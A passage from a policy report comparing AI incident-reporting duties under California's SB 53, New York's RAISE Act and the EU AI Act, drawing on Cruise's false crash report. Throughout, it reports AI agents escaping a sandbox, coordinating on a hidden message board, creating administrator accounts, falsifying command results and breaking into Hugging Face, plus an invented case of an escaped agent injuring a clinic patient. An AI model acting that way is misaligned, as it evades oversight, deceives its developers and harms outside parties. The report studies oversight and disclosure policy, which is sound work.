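NHTSA treated Cruise as knowing what its staff knew, even though the paralegal who wrote the reports said he was unaware of the dragging when he filed the first one. This approach gives companies a reason to make sure whoever writes a report has the facts. If a regulator applied it to OpenAI, it would treat the company as knowing about the agents' message board from late May 2026, when an internal team saw it.

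In November 2024, the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a criminal charge against Cruise for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can revive the case if the company breaks the terms. They noted that Cruise had sent the video on the same day, but the written report was still inaccurate.

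Quinn Emanuel had reached a milder conclusion in January, finding that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Some of the evidence supports this view. Before the NHTSA call, the team chose the full video over a shorter one because it did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball". Employees also said they had discussed the dragging fully with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies that day.

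Other evidence suggests the opposite. Two employees told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague had been relieved when the Department of Motor Vehicles did not ask about the dragging, and one recalled the colleague saying something like "we dodged a bullet". Neither employee had been at the meeting, so their accounts are second-hand. Cruise's admission is stronger evidence, although a company may accept a charge partly to avoid a trial. Most likely, few people at Cruise set out to deceive NHTSA, but several knew the agency might not have all the facts and hoped it would not ask.

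Prosecutors also gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the results and sharing some legally privileged documents. That gives other companies some reason to be candid even after a bad first report. But Cruise told the government about its internal investigation only after learning that the government had opened its own, so the case is weaker evidence that companies will correct their reports without pressure.

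### How often first reports are wrong

Cruise's settlement also produced a rare count of corrected first reports. The company reviewed all its earlier crash reports to NHTSA and amended four to add necessary details about the driving system and the incident. All four concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The NHTSA order does not include the number of reports Cruise reviewed, so the error rate can't be calculated from it.

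It is hard to find figures on how often the first notice of a data breach is late, incomplete or later amended. Laws such as the GDPR rest on the assumption that an incomplete report is worth having early. That assumption is reasonable, but good figures would help legislators decide how much a first report should contain.

First reports in NHTSA's crash data can contain errors in basic facts. NHTSA notes on its data page that companies had sometimes classified driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, and the reverse. A company should know on the first day which kind of system it makes, so more time to investigate would not have prevented this mistake, though a clearer form might have.

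When a company has filed several versions of a report, NHTSA uses the latest one in its charts. That is right for studying crashes, but a researcher studying the quality of first reports would have to compare the versions. Counting amendments would not be enough, because a high count could mean either that companies filed careless first reports or that they followed up conscientiously. A count also would not have revealed the omission in Cruise's file on the crash. In mid-October 2023, the file contained two reports, the second confirming the first, and both left out the dragging.

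### NHTSA's order since 2025

NHTSA collects these reports under its 2021 Standing General Order. At the time of the Cruise crash, companies had one calendar day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. They had to update the report on the tenth day. NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective 16 June. Companies now have five calendar days to report the most serious crashes, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

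Companies include other crashes involving fully automated vehicles in monthly reports. The order no longer requires a tenth-day report, but companies must still send an update within a month of receiving materially new or different information, according to a 2026 NHTSA document supporting the order.

The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to make it permanent through a formal rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. In a May 2026 notice, NHTSA still described the five-day and monthly duties as in force.

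A five-day deadline gives a company more time to check its facts than a one-day deadline, but the regulator may learn of a dangerous fault four days later. The longer deadline would probably not have improved Cruise's first report. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging within seven hours of the crash, and the company still left it out of its second report more than a week later.

The remaining duty to update depends on new information, and the Cruise case shows why that is a weakness. When the paralegal asked for updates before the second report, Cruise arguably had nothing new to add about the dragging, which it had known about since 3 October. Under the current order, a company that leaves a known fact out of its first report could likewise argue that it has received no new information. CIRCIA's supplementary reports also depend on new or different information. Legislators could avoid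 the problem by requiring companies to correct any important error or omission in an earlier report, regardless of when they learned the fact.

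## California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first US state law to require frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the government. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Less than seven months later, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and California officials concluded that the company had no duty to report it. The law defines a reportable incident so narrowly that, in most cases, someone must already have died or been injured.

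### Deadlines, contents and penalties

The reporting duty applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, according to the law's reporting section as reproduced by CounselStack.

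The law does not define discovery, so it leaves open whose knowledge counts. If the activity of OpenAI's agents since May had been reportable as a single incident, a deadline counted from the internal team's observation around 26 May would have fallen about 10 June, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI found the link, it would have fallen on 4 August. The statute counts from discovery, but a summary for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gives the deadline as 15 days "of the incident" on its first page and 15 days from discovery further on. If the deadline ran from the incident, Anthropic's deadline for its January break-in would have passed about six months before the company found it.

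The time limit falls to 24 hours once the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police rather than Cal OES. The rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, and nearly all of those involve harm that has already happened. Read literally, it would not cover an escaped agent that was about to shut down a hospital's computers, unless the agent had already hurt someone or had deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

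Cal OES must ask for four things in a report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. Most developers could supply these within a day or two of understanding what had happened. It is sensible not to require a root cause at this stage, but the law never requires one. The list also omits who was affected and whether the incident is still going on, which an emergency agency would want to know first.

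A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to, so it could leave a wrong first report uncorrected permanently. The SEC's rule and the pending CIRCIA rule both require updates. Another part of SB 53 partly addresses this gap. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. A prosecutor might use this ban against a developer that knowingly left out the worst fact, as Cruise did. It would be much harder to use against a developer that filed an honest report and later found it was wrong, because the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

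The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train models this large, so a year with one or two incidents would be hard to describe without identifying the developer, and the yearly report may contain little more than the number of incidents.

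Only the Attorney General can sue over a failure to report. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. By comparison, Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million over its reports of a single crash. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under the Act for failing to do so.

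California also has no routine way to find out that a company has failed to report. Before the law took effect, the advocacy group ARI predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press coverage, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

### Four definitions, tested on the Hugging Face breach

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and two of them depend on the term "catastrophic risk". The definitions, also reproduced by CounselStack, describe this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things in that incident:

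- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

| Kind of critical safety incident | What happened in the breach | Words that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or modification or removal of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury | Agents took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories, with no reported injuries | "results in death or bodily injury" |
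| Harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk | Agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack on their own, with no reported harm on the required scale | "more than 50 people" and "more than one billion dollars" |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, with no reported injuries | "causing death or bodily injury" |
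| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, created administrator accounts and falsified some command results | Arguably "designed to elicit this behavior" or "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

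Because of the injury requirement, OpenAI would probably not have to tell California if thieves stole the weights of its best model and nobody was hurt. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it without the developer's safeguards. The Act's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition, which also covers stolen weights if the theft leads to property damage.

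According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm" as a concession to opponents. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030.

The agents did two of the three things listed in the definition of catastrophic harm, and the breach fell outside that definition only because the damage was too small. A developer can usually tell within days whether its model attacked somebody without supervision. Working out the cost of the attack may take months, and the victim is better placed than the developer to know it.

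The deception definition is the only one that does not require harm, so it gives the best argument that OpenAI should have reported. OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about the agents' message board, and some agents falsified command results. But the agents may have used the board to coordinate, without meaning to hide anything from OpenAI, and the known falsifications were small tests. Creating administrator accounts subverted OpenAI's controls, but stealing a key is not obviously a "deceptive technique".

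SB 53 excludes deception only if it occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that the law expressly excluded the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking, not to see whether the agents would deceive their developer. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with safeguards off encourages a model to get around any controls it meets. That argument would not apply to the messages of 12 May, which the agents left during a training run.

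The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is probably the strongest ground for excluding the breach, and it is also the vaguest. The law sets no baseline for the increase and no method for measuring it. Some 700 agents had joined an attack on another company's production systems without being instructed to, which is good evidence that a far more damaging attack has become more likely. A cautious lawyer could argue that breaking into one AI platform is still far short of causing $1 billion in damage. Under SB 53, the developer makes this judgement first and in private, and it need not file a report if it decides that the event does not qualify.

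### "Did not meet the threshold"

The Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the breach on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. That was 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, and before METR and Redwood had finished their investigation, so much of the evidence about deception was not yet public. Cal OES may have known more than the public did, since KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

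A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the narrow duty, telling Mission Local that the law does not aim to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reason not to require a report when someone steals an AI company's customer list, but it poorly describes the Hugging Face breach, in which the AI company's own models broke in. It also fits badly with the purpose legislators wrote into the Act, which is to let the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". A capability can meet that standard before it has injured anyone.

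Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but did not consider the work finished. By September he was arguing that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach because it gave the state several ways to act. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, so it might have revealed the weaknesses in OpenAI's testing sooner. Wiener's claim is hard to check because nobody knows how the companies would have behaved under SB 1047.

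Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, was more critical at the hearing. She said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had reached the law's reporting thresholds when it passed, and "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), her office's later web page about her new bill, is less definite about the breach than Cal OES. It calls it unclear whether any incident of the past year, including the breach, met the threshold. Given the wording on deception, that is a better answer than Cal OES's.

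OpenAI could still face consequences under the same Act. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it manages the risk of models getting around oversight during internal use. It must follow that framework, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach. An investigator could ask what OpenAI's framework required when responders found agents moving around the network on 27 June, even if the law did not require OpenAI to report that discovery.

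### Filing a report

Developers and members of the public can file reports through a secure online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* provides a link and a QR code for it. Hugging Face could therefore have reported the intrusion itself, although on 16 July it did not know whose model was responsible. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, so a victim's report might go unread.

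Large developers use the same portal to send confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. A summary might mention an escape that the company did not have to report as an incident, but because it summarizes a risk assessment, a company could write it without describing specific events.

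No critical safety incident report under SB 53 is publicly known. This could mean that nothing has qualified, that companies have reported incidents in confidence, or that they have broken the law without anyone noticing. The yearly report due from January should help rule out one of these explanations. If it shows no incidents, California will have received no report that its reviewers counted during a year of AI break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

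### Proposals to widen the law

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models still in training or evaluation for serious incidents, meaning conduct that could get past an outside party's security and expose that party's confidential information.

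This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's break-ins without requiring an injury. It would not cover the false police tip, because Claude did not bypass any security to send it, or the thousands of posts on the German wiki. It might also not cover the alert of 27 June, when responders believed the agents were still inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI separately asked for better protection of internal controls, but a duty to protect those controls would not by itself require developers to report when they fail.

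The request would clarify whether SB 53 covers unfinished models. The law already applies to models that are not on sale, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A checkpoint saved early in training might not have reached that figure, even if it could already break into computers.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI found OpenAI's new account of that history "a little funny" but welcomed the proposal. He argued that it helps to have OpenAI state that a model can be dangerous before release. The legislative session had only days left, and the definitions had not changed by December.

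Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules on 18 September (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also convened four outside experts to recommend changes to the law, and told agencies to speed up work on two other laws that set standards for independent AI auditors and verifiers.

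The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and make companies prepare verified ways to contain and shut down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. Independent testers could notice incidents that the developer had missed or decided not to report. The shutdown power would also give the state a reason to want reports within hours, because it would need to know about an emergency before it could order a shutdown.

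Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

AB 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, would extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours. New York's law allows 72 hours. Under AB 1, developers would have one hour to alert an authority when lives are at imminent risk. The bill would also lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*) and place state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers.

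The bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The lower threshold alone would not cover the Hugging Face breach, because nobody is known to have been hurt in it, but the bill's separate extension to loss-of-control incidents would. Wiener supports amending his law and wants it to apply to more companies.

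A 24-hour deadline would make updates much more important. OpenAI found the connection with Hugging Face only the day after its 19 July alert, so a report filed within 24 hours of the alert might not have mentioned Hugging Face. If the developer could still choose whether to amend the report, Cal OES might never learn of that connection, the most important fact.

More reports would also mean more work for the officials who read them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It predicts that serious incidents will become more frequent and more severe, and advises the state to make sure that enough information about them reaches the government. Michael Chen, a contributor, now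 works at Cal OES, so the advice may well reach the people who run the portal. Other contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Carnegie report treats SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later policy, an approach it takes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The government trusts companies to manage their risks and then verifies what they say. The present definitions work badly for gathering evidence, because the summer's best evidence came from voluntary posts and from investigators OpenAI had invited in. Triage is a minor problem while Cal OES receives almost no reports. It could become a serious one under AB 1, because someone there would have to decide within hours whether a two-line report described a harmless escape or an attack still in progress.

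The Legislature can take up AB 1 when it returns in January, but Congress could limit what California does with the bill. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), though nobody has formally introduced it. SB 53 already allows Cal OES to let developers comply by following a federal reporting standard, provided that the standard is at least substantially equivalent to California's.

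## New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's SB 53. It gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that period can begin before the company has decided that one has happened. But New York's definition of an incident is almost identical to California's, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the Hugging Face breach in New York either.

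### The final version of the law

The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had a wider definition of an incident. According to the National Law Review, it included the theft or escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a frontier model, and a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls". A sandbox is a technical control, so under this wording the state would have had a much better case for demanding a report on the Hugging Face breach.

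Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendment, which replaced the whole text, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some descriptions still draw on older versions. Matias and Zhang, for example, say the Act requires regular audits, but the amended text contains no such requirement.

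The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out new definitions that closely follow California's, with the same compute threshold. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which should include any model on general sale.

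### When the 72 hours start

Under the Act, the time limit for reporting starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026).

The Act starts the reporting deadline when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. It does not specify which applies when the two fall on different days. A developer could argue that it may wait for its own determination. This argument is weak because a company nearly always learns the facts before its lawyers reach a conclusion, so the reasonable-belief wording would have almost no effect. A cautious company would count from the earlier of the two.

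The reasonable-belief test also depends on the facts the company has, regardless of what its staff conclude from them. In the invented Norland case, the lawyers took three days to decide that the event was reportable. If the event had met New York's definition, that would have used up the whole reporting period.

As in California, the law does not specify whose knowledge counts. This would have affected OpenAI's deadline if its agents' conduct had met the deception test. If the responders' knowledge counted, and what they found on 27 June was enough for a reasonable belief, the report would have been due on 30 June, more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face began. If only the knowledge of senior incident staff counted, it would have been due in July at the earliest.

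New York also copies California's rule that developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### An unexplained connection on a Friday evening

On Friday 8 January 2027, a monitoring tool at Norland detects that a machine running an evaluation has connected to an unfamiliar outside address. The staff on duty investigate over the weekend.

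| Time | What Norland learns | Has the 72-hour clock started? |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 pm | One test machine has connected to an unknown address | No. The cause could be a software update or a badly configured firewall |
| Saturday, 11 am | The transcript shows that the agent left its sandbox and logged in to somebody's server | Probably not, because nothing yet suggests an injury or deception |
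| Saturday, 4 pm | The server belongs to a clinic | Probably not, though Norland now has good reason to fear that someone has been hurt |
| Sunday, noon | The clinic says the server failed on Friday night and a patient received the wrong dose of a drug and was injured | Yes. The report is due at noon on Wednesday |

Norland does not have to report the unexplained alert. Reporting requires a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred, and a strange connection is poor evidence of that. However, Norland cannot wait for proof before it reports. By Sunday it has not shown that its agent caused the server to fail, but the timing and the login make this reasonable to believe. If the clinic's equipment is still giving wrong doses, Norland must also tell an appropriate authority by noon on Monday.

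Weekends count towards the deadline, because the Act measures the period in hours and makes no exception for days when the office is closed. A developer therefore needs people on duty who can read a transcript and recognise a reportable event. It should also record when it learned each fact, since a dispute about a late report would probably depend on those times.

The standard has a serious gap because the reporting section neither requires a company to investigate an alert nor sets a time limit for doing so. If Norland's staff had gone home on Friday and not read the transcript until Monday, the reporting period would have started later. The SEC's rule for public companies deals with this problem by requiring them to assess an incident without unreasonable delay.

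New York's law partly addresses this problem. Like California's, it requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. If Norland's framework had promised to examine such alerts within a day, the company could be penalized for leaving this one until Monday. But Norland writes its own framework and could make a vaguer promise.

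Norland also learned from the clinic the fact that decided whether the incident was reportable. Because most of the definition of a reportable incident depends on injury, the victim will often know before the developer that an event qualifies. A developer that never calls the owner of the other machine may never find out. As in California, the clinic could report the incident itself, though officials would not have to review its report.

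### The report and the office that receives it

A report must contain the same four things as in California: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description of it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. Norland could provide all of these by Wednesday. It would not have to name the clinic, explain how the agent got out, or state whether the other runs in the evaluation had stopped.

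As in California, developers may amend the report later but do not have to. Hochul's approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated company has modified the model involved. The amended Act leaves out that language but does not stop a developer from listing what it does not know, and officials would find such a list useful after any incident.

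Reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. On 21 September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, would be DIGIT's deputy director and oversee the Act's introduction. DIGIT made this first full-time hire just over three months before the reporting duty begins, so it may find it hard to assess a report over a weekend.

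Large frontier developers pay for the office's work on the Act and must register with it by 1 January. Each must name three people to answer questions from the authorities, so an official who receives a brief report will know whom to call. A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

As in California, the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and officials must produce an anonymised report each year. New York's yearly reports start in 2028. DIGIT can pass incident reports to other government bodies and must consider passing them to the attorney general, who enforces the Act and could sue the developer. A developer therefore has to assume that the attorney general may see a candid report.

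The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In September her office had publicised a portal for technology workers who want to report dangerous AI development. The portal may matter more than the fines, because New York would otherwise struggle to find out that a company had failed to report an incident.

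### Rules New York could add

DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, and the Department of Financial Services has said the public can report incidents once the Act is in force, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

DIGIT could make updates to incident reports compulsory without waiting for legislators. According to the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), it may adopt rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". For example, a rule could require a second report after a month, covering the cause, the affected parties and any corrections to the first.

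It is less clear whether DIGIT could require reports of escapes that injure nobody. Its power covers information that promotes safety and transparency, which is broad enough to support such a rule. But a developer could argue that legislators deliberately chose a narrow definition in March and that DIGIT cannot rewrite it. The Act sets no deadline for DIGIT to use the power.

In a policy memo responding to the Act, Matias and Zhang, of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argue that the state's reporting rules should cover more than frontier developers. One of their main arguments concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model usually cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and use it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who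 showed in June that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

The Act does not require a hospital or software company that runs someone else's model to report incidents. DIGIT probably could not fill this gap by rule, because the Act places its duties on frontier developers. A wider duty would also need a different trigger, since a small business that uses an AI agent has no safety team and often doesn't have the agent's transcripts.

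Other proposals in the memo would help even under the present law. Matias and Zhang want common standards for reporting incidents and analysing them, tools that make reporting cheaper, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem. This concern seems reasonable given the investigation of OpenAI's agents, some of which had falsified command results.

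### The argument over 72 hours

The Act's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, wanted reports sooner than California's 15 days. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, they present the shorter deadline and the reasonable-belief test as improvements. The legislature's stated aim is to keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", but an incident can end before a 15-day deadline. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face for about five days. If a developer notices an attack like that early, a report within 72 hours could reach officials while they can still warn other targets.

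The 72-hour deadline also matches the one in several data-breach laws, and the Department of Financial Services already applies it to the companies it regulates. Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide for insurance agents, explains that the department's 72 hours start when the business determines that an incident has occurred, for instance when technicians confirm a hack. The department therefore has experience with short first reports. Unlike an insurance agency, which can inspect its own computers, an AI developer may need evidence from someone else's.

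Critics of short deadlines worry about false alarms. When the department was revising its cybersecurity rule, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) argued that the proposed triggers would lead companies to report too much, and asked for a materiality threshold. The objection is weak against the RAISE Act, whose injury requirement already excludes most events. It is strongest for the deception test, which is so vague that a nervous developer might report ordinary cheating by a model. But nearly identical wording in California has led to no publicly known reports in eleven months. False alarms would be a more serious problem if New York also required reports of escapes without injury, since many of those look like the Friday connection at first.

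A more serious objection is that the reports will lack detail. Developers can answer the four questions on New York's form within three days, but they often need longer to learn how many runs or victims were involved. New York does not require a later report with the missing information.

### Reporting to several states

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists Illinois's SB 315, which starts in 2027, alongside the California and New York laws.

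The RAISE Act's duties add to those under other laws, so filing in New York does not excuse a developer from filing elsewhere. The Act allows DIGIT to send reports to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. If both states' reporting periods began at the same moment, sharing could give California a report 12 days before its own deadline.

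Like California, New York can accept an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own. A developer that chose the federal standard would have to send the state a copy of each report when it filed with the federal authorities.

The White House objects to state regulation on broader grounds. An official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. New York's and California's incident reporting rules conflict very little. They use the same definition and require the same four facts, so a developer could normally send both states the same report within New York's 72-hour deadline. That would no longer work if California passed AB 1, which has a 24-hour deadline and a wider definition.

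## The European Union's staged schedule

The European Union expects much more than New York and California, where a developer can send both states the same four facts and never correct them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed calls for a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report that includes the root cause. Both companies told the European Commission about the break-ins before disclosing them publicly in July 2026. Some lawyers argue that the Act did not require this, because the break-ins happened during tests.

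### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* requires providers of these models to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

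The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines in days and lists what reports should contain, which Article 55 does not. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission, and it came out in July 2025. Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter covers incidents. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter.

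The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta declined to sign when the Code came out. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), Article 55 still binds companies that have not signed, but they can show compliance by other appropriate means. Such a company would have to persuade the AI Office that it had reported without undue delay, and the Office would probably compare its reporting times with the Code's deadlines.

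Under the Code's opening provisions, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory that files a report on the sixth day instead of the fifth has broken a commitment but not necessarily the law, since the Commission's power to impose fines comes from the Act.

### Finding an incident and filing the first report

Commitment 9 first requires developers to consider ways of finding incidents, such as collecting users' feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, paying people who find flaws, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. Developers must also review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must tell users, and companies that build on the model, how to report an incident to the developer or the AI Office.

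Most of these methods are for finding harm that a released model has done. They would have helped less with the break-ins of 2026, because the evidence was in the developers' own test records. The suggested methods do include analysing logs and monitoring models' hidden reasoning, but the measure that suggests them covers models already on the market. Commitment 9 does not specifically require a developer to search its evaluation transcripts, which is how Anthropic found its incidents.

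The deadline for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights

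A developer has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, probably because an attack can spread to other victims within days, while it can take longer to work out whether a chatbot contributed to somebody's death.

A developer must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, which can be later than when it learns of the incident. OpenAI had read about the Hugging Face breach before it linked the breach to its own agents on 20 July, but its five days would have run from that date and ended on 25 July. As in California and New York, the text does not settle whose awareness counts. It also excuses late reports "in exceptional circumstances", without giving examples.

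The first report must contain seven things, to the best of the developer's knowledge:

- when the incident started and ended, or the best approximation
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- a description of the available evidence of the model's involvement
- what the developer has done or plans to do
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

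An official who received this report would know whom to call and whether to warn other developers. The official would not necessarily learn either from the four facts that California and New York require. If the developer does not yet have one of the seven facts, it must say so in the report, as the SEC also requires.

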